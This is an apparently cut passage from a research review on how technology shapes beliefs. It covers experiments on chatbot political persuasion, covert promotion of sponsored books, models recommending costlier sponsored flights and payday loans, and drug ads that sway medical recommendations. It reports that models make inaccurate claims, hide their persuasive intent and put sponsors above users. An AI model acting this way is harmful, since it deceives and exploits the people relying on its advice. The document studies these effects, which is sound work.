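Statisticians often compare different outcomes by dividing each effect by how much the outcome normally varies. By this measure, a typical difference in plough use between countries reduces women's labour force participation by 38 per cent of its usual variation, and their share of seats in parliament by 25 per cent of its own. These figures measure how unusual each change is. Deciding which change matters more would require a judgement about what makes a life or a society go well.

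Television changed behaviour faster than the plough did, and the pill may have been nearly as fast as television. It is harder to compare how long the effects last, because Fox News was still broadcasting in 2004 and the pill is still on sale. Only the plough study observes people after the cause has gone. For example, neither an accountant in Chicago nor her parents plough, but their ancestors' farming may still influence whether women in the family work.

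Intention doesn't separate the two groups either. Farmers who bought ploughs wanted more grain, and the soap operas were entertainment. The pill, by contrast, was developed partly because the campaigner Margaret Sanger persuaded the heiress Katherine McCormick to fund research on it in 1950. Sanger wanted effective contraception, a much narrower aim than changing who went to law school.

These cases count against assuming that direct influence is the larger danger, because the indirect technologies seem to have changed deep norms, mostly without anyone trying to. The television cases also show that mass media influenced votes and family size without personal profiles or machine learning, though they can't show how much those features would add.

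### Which technologies researchers choose to study

The comparison also depends on which cases researchers choose. They study the plough and the pill because someone already suspected that these had changed society. Thousands of other tools, such as the wheelbarrow, may not have changed people's values, so the average indirect technology is probably much less influential than these two.

Media studies have a similar problem, because a channel that changes nothing attracts less interest than one that may have decided an election. An effect of farming has to last for centuries to appear in modern data, whereas researchers can detect an effect of television within one electoral cycle. Comparing the plough with Fox News therefore makes indirect influence look more durable than it usually is.

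Researchers also can't use a natural experiment to study a technology that reached everyone at once, however much it changed people, because there is no unaffected group for comparison. A fair test would measure the same outcomes for a random sample of technologies, including forgotten ones. The famous cases can refute the claim that only direct influence changes people deeply, but they can't show whether direct or indirect influence usually has the larger effect.

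### Technology in moral revolutions

Direct and indirect influence can also combine. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) examine four historical episodes of radical moral change in which technology played a noteworthy part. They find that technology can stabilise or destabilise a moral system, and can make morally important things visible or invisible. Most of the mechanisms in Danaher and Sætra's list work through options and costs, but changing what is visible is direct influence.

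The plough may have stabilised a moral system that gave men and women unequal roles. Alesina and colleagues suggest that societies with such norms can write them into laws on property, voting and parental leave, which then sustain the norms after people leave farming. Lawmakers would pass such laws because of their beliefs, so a technology that indirectly influences one generation's beliefs can restrict the next generation's options.

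Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) argue in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that some moral changes pass quietly while others cause fierce public arguments because they leave people unsure which values apply. The pill, for example, led people to question how much chastity and fidelity mattered compared with privacy and a woman's control over her own fertility. A technology can also cause such uncertainty before anyone uses it. Nickel and colleagues give the example of a chip that would let parents select their children's characteristics.

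Uncertainty gives campaigners an opportunity to persuade. The historian Robert Baker argues that moral revolutions depend on dissidents who set out to replace the old morality. One of his examples is the women who demanded public toilets in nineteenth-century Britain, against prevailing ideas of femininity. Nickel and colleagues reply that he neglects the social and technical changes behind such campaigns, including the invention of the flushing toilet. It gave the women something practical to demand, but they still had to persuade people that they should have it.

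If this is how moral revolutions usually work, part of the pill's effect on careers may have come from feminists who persuaded women to use their new freedom, which would make the effect partly direct. A recommender system might likewise have its greatest influence after some other technology has made people unsure what to think, because it would help choose which arguments they encounter.

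## Experiments on changing beliefs and votes through conversation

The Fox News study relied on cable companies' contracts for a comparison group. Researchers who study chatbots can create their own by randomly choosing who talks to the chatbot.

### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Participants, usually people who take surveys online for pay, rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100.
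2. A computer assigns each of them at random either to talk with a language model that has instructions to persuade them, or to a control group. Some experiments add a group that talks with a human persuader.
3. Participants rate the statement again straight after the conversation.
4. In some experiments they rate it once more, weeks or months later.

The effect is the change among people who talked with the persuading model minus the change in the control group, a comparison like the one in the Fox News study. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little without crossing the middle of the scale, not that 10 per cent of people changed sides. Points on the scale therefore aren't comparable with the persuasion rates for Fox News, which measure how many people changed their votes.

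### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reported the largest of these experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The average effect on their views was 9.4 points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original change.

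The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what increased the effect, and used another model to check the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims. The table shows the main results.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points | Change in the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Up, among models with the same later training |
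| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models: a second model picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: training on earlier successful conversations | 0.3, indistinguishable from zero | +4.9 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | – |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The third row covers a form of post-training aimed at persuasion. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind, then used it to choose each reply from at least 12 drafts. Burtell and Woodside had suggested that AI might gain an advantage this way. The method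 raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, so a model this persuasive doesn't have to be controlled by one of a few large companies.

Models told to use facts and evidence were more persuasive than models told to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

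Many of the extra claims were wrong. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use information. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect reached 15.9 points and about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to keep producing facts may start making false claims because it runs out of true ones.

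### Voters in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with an AI model changed people's support for candidates. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

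The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. Talking for about six minutes with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to the journal's peer review file. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

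Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* reports that the effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, reaching around 10 points among voters who opposed the candidate the model argued for. The largest shift came from an experiment with 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans probably had much less settled views on psychedelics than on Donald Trump, whom they had been hearing about for years.

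A shift of 3.9 points would rarely change a vote by itself. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means complete support for Harris will still vote for Trump. The shift is most likely to change votes among people near the middle of the scale.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the models were also less accurate when they argued for the political right, even though the models had been told to be truthful. Two rival campaigns using the same chatbot might therefore mislead their audiences to different degrees without either intending to.

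### Comparisons with human persuaders

These results don't show whether a person could have done as well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with people, with 17,422 participants in total. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference indistinguishable from zero. An earlier meta-analysis by Huang and Wang (2023) also found that AI was no more persuasive than people on average.

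The average of 0.02 combines very different comparisons. Seven of the 12 results came from single written messages rather than conversations, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. Almost half of the participants came from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), where the human persuaders appeared in videos and couldn't respond to participants. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that models do better in conversation, but seven studies are too few to be sure.

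*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders. In the first three experiments, people exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with either a model or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

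| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey-takers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Of the participants who had opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person. These shares are close to a persuasion rate, but they include people who would have switched anyway.

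The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After eight hours of this coaching, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. But when the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters had been writing about 54 words every 95 seconds, while the models produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. At human speed, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

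The models therefore seem to have won by saying more rather than by wording their arguments better. That advantage might shrink in speech, where a machine can't talk much faster than a person without becoming hard to follow. But the restricted models still matched some of the world's best debaters.

### From opinions to donations

In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations of real money. Each participant talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. Most of the model's lead came from larger gifts, though it also persuaded more people to give.

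The model had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. The choice of facts seems to matter, because changing behaviour may require a different approach from changing opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), several of the same researchers found that information about an issue was among the best ways to change attitudes to it but the least effective way to get people to sign a petition. Studies that measure only opinions may therefore predict behaviour poorly. Experiments with purchases test effects on behaviour in a commercial setting.

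The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the follow-up survey five to ten months after a conversation about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 bonus, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

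### The cost of persuading a voter

Every participant in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated what this would cost.

The first experiment was about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that American states charge their residents. A chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. Here, each point means one more person in every 100 supported the policy. It made no difference whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human. In a second experiment, the chatbot did no better than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds.

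Chen and colleagues then bought advertisements inviting people to chat, and divided the cost of each conversation by its long-term effect. For example, a conversation that costs $3.68 and has a 5 per cent chance of persuading someone costs about $74 per persuaded voter.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
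| Chatbot, through advertisements on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through the same advertisements with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that the video would be only 1 per cent as effective outside the experiment, because people ignore advertisements, but that the chatbot would remain fully effective. The 1 per cent figure was the lowest guess from 12 experts they surveyed. The median guess was 14 per cent, which would cut the video's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot, and that people on the survey site engaged with the chatbot more than those who came through Meta.

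Reaching enough people is another obstacle. Of 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, so even if the chatbot talked to all of them, it would win only about 5,500 supporters.

Newer models may be more persuasive than the ones Chen and colleagues tested. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment, begun in August 2025, in which chatbots outperformed a short campaign video on immigration. But doubling a chatbot's effect would only halve the cost per persuaded voter. A campaign would also still have to get people to start the conversation, which a company wouldn't have to do if people already used its chatbot every day.

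### Argument and hidden influence

If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many claims, they persuade through argument, and users can read, check and reply to each claim. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so this isn't manipulation if the claims are honest. The main worry is then that the claims may be false, which is also a worry about newspapers and politicians. This weakens the case for a new kind of risk, since chatbots in the experiments didn't need to control people or exploit their secret weaknesses to have large effects.

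Some evidence also suggests that people can allow for a chatbot's bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Those who had first read that it was biased against their party found it less persuasive. This fits Susser and colleagues' view that people can take an influence into account once they know about it, though the Fox News results suggested that viewers might not.

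People are much worse at judging the claims themselves. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Rosenberg's worry that facts will arrive too fast to check seems realistic at a rate of 37 claims in 15 minutes.

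It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, whatever the claims say. Persuading them this way would exploit a weakness in judgement, so it could count as manipulation even though they can see the whole conversation.

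The follow-up survey gives a small reason to doubt this last explanation. Psychologists expect opinions to fade faster when people haven't thought carefully about the arguments, but the models' effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did.

Most of these models also had instructions to argue openly for a position, so the experiments can't rule out that hidden influence would work too. For example, a chatbot that people trusted as neutral might sway them by leaving out the arguments for one side.

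### Personalisation and live replies

Burtell and Woodside expected personalisation, among other features, to make AI unusually persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one.

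Other results are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when given opponents' demographic details, but also large studies that found little benefit from targeting. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals written for the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones, so personalising with poor data could make a company's appeals less effective.

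These experiments used only a few facts about each person, so they can't show what a model could do with someone's private messages or years of chat history. They are still evidence against the common assumption that a basic profile is enough to make a chatbot much more persuasive.

Even a model with no profile of the user adapts to what the user types. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message by the same model. Live adaptation may explain this, but a conversation also lasts longer and contains more claims. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. To isolate the effect of live replies, an experiment would have to compare a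 conversation to a fixed text of the same length and number of claims.

### One conversation and years of daily use

Someone who uses a chatbot every day may have thousands of conversations with it, so results from a single conversation could understate or overstate the total effect. Ten conversations would add up to a change of 19 points if each left a separate, lasting change of 1.9, but the total might stay close to 1.9 if later conversations mostly repeated familiar arguments.

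Trust could also change with use. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people grow attached to them. But in an experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders tried to influence people's answers to a quiz, and Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions while the humans did not. Quiz-takers may have grown wary of Claude because some of its advice was wrong, but people can rarely check political claims against a list of correct answers.

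People who sign up to discuss politics for pay may also differ from people who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or worried. Participants know the conversation is part of a study, and afterwards they go back to their usual friends and news. A heavy user might spend less time with people who would disagree with the chatbot, but that change would take much longer than 15 minutes.

The experiments also mostly measure opinions on particular policies, which are easier to change than what a person wants from life. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closer to measuring the latter, and found shifts in moral judgements that lasted at least two weeks. In *Talk2AI* (2026), 770 Italians discussed the same topic with a model once a week for four weeks, so researchers could follow their opinions across several conversations. To measure the effect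 of years of use, researchers would need to follow people for much longer and compare them with similar people who didn't use a chatbot, and such people are becoming harder to find.

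## Experiments on selling through chatbots

Most of the political experiments measured what people said they believed. When people shop, researchers can observe what they choose, and companies have a financial reason to influence those choices.

### A bookshop with sponsored titles

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive after the study. The catalogue contained 5,495 Kindle books with an average price of $7.40. Software randomly assigned "sponsored" status to a fifth of the books that each participant saw, although no publisher had paid for this.

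Some participants used an ordinary search page, which listed ten books at a time. The others talked with a chatbot, which looked up five books at a time and ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers compared five ways of promoting the sponsored books:

- **Search placement:** the search page put sponsored books at the top, without a label.
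- **Chat placement:** the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Active persuasion:** the layout was the same, but the chatbot had instructions to persuade the participant to choose a sponsored book.
- **Persuasion with labels:** participants also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
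- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade participants without letting them notice.

The first three groups took part in January 2026 and the other two in February, with about 400 people in each group.

| Method | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
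| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People who paid no attention to sponsorship would have chosen a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Search placement did no better, within the margin of error. Chat placement did slightly better than chance, but its lead over search placement was small enough to be luck. The large increase came when the chatbot made a sales pitch, so talking to a chatbot doesn't by itself seem to make people much easier to steer.

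The persuasion rate for active persuasion, compared with search placement, is

(61.2 − 22.4)/(100 − 22.4) = 0.50, or 50 per cent

If the pitch put nobody off, half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book chose a sponsored one instead. The same calculation gives 43 per cent with labels and 24 per cent with concealment.

These rates are higher than most rates for political messages, such as 15.6 per cent for door-to-door canvassing in New Haven. But switching between two unfamiliar free books is much easier than deciding to go out and vote. The search page was also a weak comparison, because it gave sponsored books a better position but no sales pitch. Real search advertisements usually include text written to attract customers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much better a chatbot sells than a well-written advertisement.

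All five models were effective. With active persuasion, the share of people choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 68 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Only about 80 people talked with each model, and no difference between models was clear after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

### How the chatbots sold the books

Salvi and colleagues used three other language models to identify the sales tactics in 1,207 conversations, and counted a tactic only when all three models found it. On a small sample, these labels closely matched those of two human researchers. The table shows how differently the chatbots treated sponsored and unsponsored books.

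| Difference in treatment | Active persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words describing sponsored books | 67 | 29 |
| Linking sponsored books to the participant's own tastes | 65 points more often | 33 points more often |
| Giving caveats or warnings about other books | 55 points more often | 38 points more often |
| Describing other books in a flat, minimal way | 42 points more often | 8 points more often |

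With active persuasion, the chatbots were also 96 percentage points more likely to use superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books, and 43 points more likely to claim critical acclaim that the catalogue didn't confirm. Plainly false claims were rare, at 3 points.

Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the alternatives, through warnings or dull descriptions. They were also more likely to choose it when the chatbot linked it to their tastes, though this association was weaker. The chatbots selected their own tactics in response to each participant, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. For example, a chatbot might have pushed harder with someone who already seemed interested.

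In the political experiments, models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, but here the descriptions of sponsored books scored lower than the others on a measure of analytical language. People can check a factual claim, such as one about tuition fees, but a dull sentence about an excellent novel may contain nothing false to find. It is also hard for shoppers to notice what the description leaves out unless they already know the book.

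Concealed persuasion comes close to what Susser and colleagues call manipulation, because the chatbot deliberately hid its influence and relied on people's trust in its advice. The share of people who chose sponsored books was almost twice as high as with search placement, but much lower than with the open pitch. The change in tactics seems to explain most of the difference between the two chatbot groups, since the measures of tactics and language together accounted for all but 1.7 of the 20.5 percentage points. A company that hides its influence this way may therefore have to accept fewer sales in exchange for a lower risk of discovery.

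### What participants noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion, and those who had then identified the products they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those products that were sponsored, counted as zero for anyone who reported no bias. The low scores are mostly due to participants who noticed nothing. With active persuasion, 22.3 per cent of participants reported bias, and on average 80 per cent of the products they identified were sponsored.

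Some of the people who reported bias were probably guessing. In the search group, 11.7 per cent reported it, but they identified the sponsored books about as well as if they had chosen at random. In the concealed-persuasion group, 14.6 per cent reported bias, a share statistically indistinguishable from the search group's. The people who reported it there had an average accuracy of 68 per cent, so a few had detected the chatbot's bias.

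Two other studies found that people miss this kind of promotion. The first is *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), though Salvi and colleagues describe such early experiments as limited to simple choices between two options or to constrained laboratory settings. The second, *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang and colleagues, 2025), tested a chatbot that wove personalised advertisements into its answers. Its 179 participants struggled to spot the advertisements and preferred answers that contained hidden ones.

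People may prefer such an answer because it reads well or seems more specific, but that doesn't mean they would accept the advertisement if they knew about it. In the bookshop, people who used the chatbot rated the experience higher than people who used the search page (about 4.2 against 3.8 out of 5 in the groups without labels or concealment), but they were no more confident that they had found a suitable book.

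### Whether labels protect buyers

The most obvious remedy is to tell people which products are sponsored. In the bookshop, 61.2 per cent of people chose a sponsored book without labels and a warning, compared with 55.5 per cent with them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The labels and warning may therefore have done nothing, or they may have prevented about a quarter of the sponsored choices. The two groups also took part in different months, which makes the comparison less reliable.

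Even a fall of 15.2 points would leave 46 per cent of people choosing a sponsored book, about twice the share with search placement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the chatbot kept much of its influence despite this label and warning, but only weak evidence that they had no effect.

The labels may have failed partly because they appeared only on sponsored books, while the chatbots also steered people by describing the other books in discouraging terms. A shopper could discount the praise for a thriller labeled "Sponsored" and still believe the chatbot's warning that the next book is slow. The chatbots used nearly the same tactics with labels as without, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

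Only 39.9 per cent of the people who saw labels reported any bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed the labels but not taken them into account when judging the chatbot. Some people may also not regard openly labelled promotion as bias. The detection accuracy of 35.1 per cent therefore doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of people missed the labels.

Labels can also change what people think of an advertisement. *LLMAdBench*, by Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), collected human judgements of advertisements in chatbot answers to 258 real or realistic requests.

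The researchers varied where the advertisement appeared in each answer and whether it had a label, but kept the wording almost the same. People tended to like an answer less when the advertisement was easier to notice. When the advertisement had a label, they preferred it nearer the end of the answer.

A company that follows these preferences would put labelled advertisements where fewer people see them, and advertisers may not want to pay for those placements. Ai and colleagues asked people which advertisement they would rather click if they had to choose one, so the results don't show whether labels change purchases.

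### The dollar test and the debriefing

A steered choice does less harm if the buyer is happy with the book. Salvi and colleagues measured how much participants valued their books by offering each person $1 to give theirs up. They had offered $2 in a pilot, but almost everyone took the money.

Between 30 and 39 per cent of people in each group kept the book, and no difference between groups was statistically clear. The share was 37.6 per cent with active persuasion and 33.1 per cent after search placement. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, since those who had merely gone along with the pitch would have taken the dollar.

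The 95 per cent interval for the difference between those two groups runs from 4.7 points lower with persuasion to 13.8 points higher, so the test rules out only a large loss of interest, not a small one. About two-thirds of all participants preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost several times as much. Most participants evidently didn't care much which book they got, and people with weak preferences are probably easier to steer.

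The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the dollar again. The share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points after chat placement and by 1.2 points after search placement. The 1.2-point drop could be due to chance.

These falls are larger as a share of the people who had kept their books. After active persuasion, 26 of those 152 people (about 17 per cent) now took the dollar. After search placement, 10 of 133 (about 8 per cent) did. Most people stood by their choice, but a minority changed their minds once they knew about the influence, as Susser and colleagues would expect. Some may have been reacting to the explanation itself, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation.

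People who had seen labels already knew which books were sponsored, but they changed their minds about as often as people who had not seen labels. This suggests that the explanation gave them information the labels had not, such as how the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

### Losses to buyers and human salespeople

The bookshop experiment hardly tested whether steering harms buyers. The software chose sponsored books at random from those that matched a request, so they were on average as suitable as the other matches. Someone who wanted a detective story and accepted the sponsored one probably lost very little. Participants also didn't pay for their books, so a high price was no reason to refuse one.

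Real sponsors don't choose products at random. A company may pay to promote a product because it has a high profit margin, or because it sells badly without help. In the model of glossy products by Acemoglu and colleagues, buyers lose because the platform steers them to products whose faults are hard to see. To test this, an experiment would need sponsored products that were worse or more expensive than the alternatives, and buyers who spent their own money. Those buyers might resist the sponsored products more strongly. But Salvi and colleagues point out that an advertiser who matched products to each shopper could have even more influence than the chatbots in their experiment did.

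The experiment also had no human salesperson for comparison, so the persuasion rate of 50 per cent doesn't show that a chatbot is unusually good at selling. A bookseller with a commission on certain titles could praise them, link them to a customer's tastes and say little about the rest. The closest evidence is the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which a model raised more money than professional canvassers, but asking for a donation differs from recommending a product.

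Each participant shopped only once, for one type of product, so the effect of repeated use is as uncertain here as in the political experiments.

### Models that recommend the more expensive flight

Other researchers have tested the models without shoppers, to see what they recommend when a company's interests conflict with a user's. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant on a travel site with sponsorship deals. For a user who wanted to fly to Mumbai, the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a flight on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although their instructions only mildly encouraged it.

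In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten freely available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. The OpenAI models averaged 53 per cent.

The user's wealth affected the models' recommendations more than the site's profit did. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the user had $500, it recommended the sponsored flight in 10 to 15 per cent of trials, compared with about 90 per cent when the user had $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed the recommendation rate by no more than 7 percentage points. The recommendations may have reflected what the user could afford, but paying twice as much for a similar flight has no obvious benefit even for a rich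 traveller.

The researchers then tested whether adding a sentence to the user's request would counteract the sponsorship. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten freely available models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
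| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the ten freely available models, that instruction worked almost as well without a table, so the effect of the table alone is unknown. The remedy also suits flights better than novels, because readers can't use a simple rule like the lowest price to ask for the best book. Users also have to suspect a problem before they think of adding the sentence.

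A company could instead give its model better instructions. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45 to 26 per cent. The user's request for a table reduced GPT-4o's rate to zero, perhaps because the request gave it a precise rule for choosing.

The exact percentages depend on how researchers score the answers. Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same replies from the ten freely available models, and got sponsored recommendation rates of 47, 65 and 71 per cent. The result for the comparison table varied much less, from 1 to 2 per cent. Ai and colleagues separately tested eight leading models as judges of advertisements, and found that even the most consistent reversed about a quarter of their decisions when two answers swapped places. Large differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy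 than any single percentage.

Another test involved payday loans, small high-interest loans that could do more harm than an expensive flight. The models were instructed to promote payday lenders to a user who described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. But the scoring software counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, even if the reply warned against borrowing. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2 per cent, but 30 replies are too few to support such a precise estimate.

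These tests don't show how often people receive such advice from real products, because researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves and reached the models through an API, a connection meant for software. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) argues that audits of product recommendations should use the websites that consumers use, since companies' design choices there can also affect the answers. Tests without shoppers also don't show how many people would follow the advice, since a traveller who saw both prices might book the cheaper flight.

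### Drug advertisements that influence the model

A model may favour a sponsor even without being told to. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. The researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by doctors, each with a choice of treatments. In some trials, they placed a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before the case.

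The models chose the drug in 35 per cent of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6 per cent with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. The models could read the label, but the advertisement still affected their recommendations.

The change was often between medically appropriate treatments, and the advertisements didn't clearly lead the models to recommend unsuitable drugs or unsupported supplements. That limits the harm to any one patient but makes the influence harder to detect, because a doctor reviewing a single answer could find nothing wrong with it. The researchers found the effect by comparing 258,559 answers, some produced with advertisements and some without. A small shift between equally suitable drugs could matter financially if one cost much more, though the study didn't measure costs, prescriptions or patients' health.

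In a sample of written answers, the models mentioned the advertisement only 29.9 per cent of the time but repeated its claims more often. A patient who saw only the answer would often have no sign that an advertisement had affected it. Placing advertisements below the answer, as ChatGPT does, prevents this influence only if the model doesn't read them before it answers.

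## Field experiments on social media feeds and online advertisements

People who signed up for the bookshop experiment knew they were taking part in a study, and they shopped only once. In a field experiment, researchers study people using real products in daily life. They give some randomly chosen users a different feed, or no advertisements, and compare them with users whose product is unchanged. Most of these experiments need the cooperation of the company that runs the product, and company employees have helped run several.

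### eBay's search advertisements

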